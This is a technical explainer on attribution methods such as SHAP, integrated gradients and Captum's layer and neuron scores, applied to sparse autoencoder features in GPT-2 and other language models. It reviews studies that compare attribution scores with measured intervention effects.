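Neuron IG treats a hidden unit as if it were the network's output. For h₂ it gives scores of −0.8, 0 and 0.9, which add up to the unit's activation of 0.1. The conductance scores for h₂ are these scores multiplied by −2, because conductance includes the unit's effect on the network's output.

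Captum's list of layer methods includes neither KernelSHAP nor Shapley sampling. To get Shapley values for hidden units, a user can split the network after the layer that contains them and treat the later part as a model that takes that layer's activations as input. Either library can then explain that model.

Captum has two other groups of methods, which score concepts and training examples instead of inputs or units. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) takes examples of a concept chosen by the user, such as striped objects, and finds the matching direction in a hidden layer. It then tests whether moving in that direction changes the prediction. TracIn estimates how much each training example influenced a prediction by comparing gradients at several points during training.

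### How far SHAP reaches into a network

In PyTorch, SHAP's GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer can each take a model paired with one of its layers and return scores for the values entering that layer. Neither has a counterpart to Captum's neuron attribution, though a user can get one by wrapping the network so that it returns a hidden unit's activation.

SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* applies GradientExplainer to a convolutional layer of an image network, with 200 samples per explanation. It argues that predictions are easier to explain from later layers because they are closer to the output. The explanation can still be larger than one for the input image, because the chosen layer receives 128 maps of 112 × 112 values, more than ten times as many numbers as the image contains.

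Captum scores a layer's output by default, while SHAP scores its input. To compare their scores for the same activations, a user has to turn on Captum's option to score layer inputs or give SHAP the next layer.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Single hidden units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

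x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations, vᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises this error while penalising active features. Marks and colleagues report that the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in their model.

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it most. A feature that is active in angry reviews might get the label "anger", but the label doesn't show that the language model uses the feature for anything. Attribution methods are one way to test whether it does.

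### The GPT-2 study

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They applied an SAE with 32,768 features to the output of the model's eighth layer (layer 7, counting from zero) and read the features at the last token of film-review sentences from SST-2.

They then trained two classifiers to predict a sentence's sentiment from the SAE features. The linear one reached 76% accuracy. The other, a network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, reached 74%. It used only the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5% of sentences. For comparison, a classifier based on a list of sentiment words reached 63%.

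SHAP, IG and gradient times input (with the baseline subtracted from the input) each explained the classifiers' outputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences to get a global ranking.

On the linear classifier the three rankings were identical, as they must be for any linear model with matching baselines. On the small network, the Spearman correlations between score sizes were:

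| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| IG and gradient times input | 0.80 |
| SHAP and IG | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient times input | 0.42 |

SHAP's scores for the small network came from DeepExplainer, so they are DeepSHAP scores rather than exact Shapley values. In a network with one hidden layer, DeepSHAP and IG give equal scores if they use the same baselines. Here, DeepExplainer averaged its scores over 100 background sentences, while IG used the average of those sentences as its single baseline. Apart from small numerical errors, the correlation is therefore 0.62 rather than 1 because the baselines differed, not because Shapley values differ from IG.

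### Scores against measured effects

To measure what a feature does in GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased its activation at the last token and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Importance is the correlation between the size of the scores and the size of these changes. Direction is the correlation between the signed scores and the signed changes. The table covers all 116 features, and an asterisk marks results still significant after correction for multiple tests.

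| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | classifier weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small network | IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small network | gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Small network | size of input weights | −0.011 | no sign |

A correlation of 0.28 is weak, since one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. With 116 features, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.10 to 0.44. When the researchers changed the features at every token instead of only the last one, the importance correlations for the small network fell to 0.21 for SHAP and 0.15 for IG, and neither was significant. In ten random draws of 20 features, no result was significant after correction, though samples this small can't rule out a moderate correlation.

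Part of the importance correlation may also come from the features' scales. The researchers increased each feature in proportion to its typical activation, so a feature with large activations was increased more and also tended to get a larger attribution score, whether or not the classifier and GPT-2 used it in the same way. The linear classifier's weights don't depend on scale in this way, and their importance correlation was only 0.096.

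### Why the average lost its direction

The averaging can explain much of the lack of any correlation in direction, so this lack may not be a serious failure of SHAP and IG. For the linear classifier, Xie and Al-Moubayed show that a feature's global score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean activation in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same data, so the true difference is zero and the measured difference is mostly sampling error.

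Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and a long-run average activation of 1.00. If its average in the background sample is 1.05, its global score is about −0.10, and if that average is 0.95, the score is +0.10. The feature pushes the classifier towards "positive" in both cases, but the sign of its global score depends on which 100 sentences the researchers drew for the background sample.

DeepSHAP has the same problem on the small network. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every score, so the scores cancel when averaged if both come from the same pool of sentences. SHAP's documentation describes 100 background samples as enough for a good estimate, which may well be true for a single sentence. But averaging signed scores over thousands of typical sentences removes the signal and leaves the error from the background samples. SHAP's bar chart avoids this by averaging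 absolute scores.

This cancellation doesn't affect the linear classifier's weights, which may be why they did much better on direction (0.410). Repeating the global analysis with several background samples would test this explanation. The study's ten random draws varied the features but not the background.

Scores for individual sentences also avoid the cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the global scores on 100 sentences by setting features to zero and recording the effect. Among the features active in each sentence, the average correlations were:

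| Classifier | Importance: sentence, global | Direction: sentence, global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.202, 0.285 | 0.144, −0.311 |
| Small network | 0.077, 0.371 | 0.094, −0.438 |

They conclude that sentence-level scores are better for direction and that averaging destroys this information. Averaging does matter, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because all 100 sentences share the same global scores. One unlucky set of signs in those scores would produce negative correlations for most of the sentences. The sentence-level correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are weak on their own.

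### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. One edit deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and the other added a clause such as "it was awful." to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the features whose activations had changed got higher scores than randomly chosen features. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

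| Score | Inserted sentiment | Deleted sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, for the sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP, IG, gradient times input, global | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Classifier weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The methods recovered inserted sentiment well but did no better than chance on deletions. GPT-2's word preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the edits had an effect. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and warn against treating a null result as proof that no feature was involved.

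The two edits also differ in position and wording. The added clause always puts the sentiment word just before the final full stop, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. The added clauses also share the same wording. This may be why the global ranking, which is the same for every sentence, did as well as SHAP's scores for individual sentences. Adding a word in the middle of a sentence and deleting a word at the end would separate these effects.

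### Why agreement is weak evidence

SHAP, IG and gradient times input explained the same classifier using nearly the same baseline. If that classifier relies on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use, all three methods will give the feature a high score, so their agreement won't help detect the mistake.

Suppose features A and B are always active together, but GPT-2 uses only A to predict the next word. A sentiment classifier trained on these features can predict equally well from either, and a penalty on its weights may leave it using only B. The three methods will then agree that B matters and A doesn't. This is correct for the classifier, but removing B from GPT-2 would not change its predictions.

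Disagreement between two rankings is more informative than agreement. If two rankings have a correlation of r with each other, they can't both have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with the true ranking. For SHAP and gradient times input, r = 0.42, so at least one of them has a correlation of about 0.84 or less with the true ranking. High agreement doesn't show that either ranking is accurate, because two rankings with a correlation of 0.80 can both be unrelated to the true one.

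The checks for conflicting tabular rankings can therefore show whether two methods explain the same thing, but confirming that the explanation is right requires intervening on the model. Removing one feature at a time still misses features that can substitute for each other, so a feature's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing it without being wrong.

### Tests on the language model itself

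The GPT-2 study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and it measures effects with a single pair of words. Its main limitation is that the scores explain a separate classifier while the interventions change GPT-2, so the weak correlations could come from the attribution methods or from the gap between the two models.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, provide evidence that the gap matters. They tested SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic. Instead of explaining a classifier, they computed gradients of the language model's own answer:

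predicted effect = average of Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)

H is the list of activations, Δ(H) is the change an intervention makes to them, and F is the log-probability of the answer. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature. The researchers compared these predictions with those of linear probes, each of which regresses the answer's log-probability on one feature's activation.

When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases where there was one, compared with 17–35% for the probes. On GPT-2, the gradient was right in 92% of these cases and the probes in 21%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the last token, and many features were active only at earlier tokens.

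The choice of method also affected which features looked useful. Choosing by gradient found the feature with the largest measured effect in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, while choosing by probe coefficient found it in one. In one example, which the researchers chose after seeing their main results, Gemma 2 9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Removing the feature that a statistical search had ranked first barely changed that rate, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. A single backward pass closely predicted both results.

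Guo and colleagues trace the probes' errors to three causes. A probe fits a slope across different prompts, which may not match the model's response to a small change in one prompt. It also credits a feature with the effects of other features that vary with it, as with A and B above. Finally, the size of an ablation and the model's sensitivity to it can vary together across prompts, which one fixed coefficient can't capture.

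The gradient's predictions were almost exact for small changes, but most were wrong by more than half when the researchers pushed features to five times their maximum natural activation. In Pythia-70M, a smaller language model, Marks and colleagues had found that a single gradient estimated the effects of most SAE features well but underestimated those in the earliest layers. IG with ten steps was much more accurate there, so they used it in their experiments.

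Given these results, the gap between the classifier and GPT-2 could plausibly explain the weak correlations in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study. The results also contradict any broader conclusion that gradient attributions of SAE features are unfaithful. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports a similar success in a vision model. Changing the top-scored features moved the target feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. The top-scored features also received larger changes, but their effect per unit of change was still about ten times that of the random features.

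Neither Guo and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues tested SHAP, so we don't yet know how well Shapley values predict such effects. The test would be practical on GPT-2 Small. A user could insert the SAE into the network, treat everything after it as the model to explain, and use zero activations as the baseline for both IG and Shapley sampling. Only the active features would then need scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that an average of 23 of their 116 features were active in a sentence. With 23 active features, 25 random orders would take 575 forward passes, and removing each feature once to check the rankings would take another 23.
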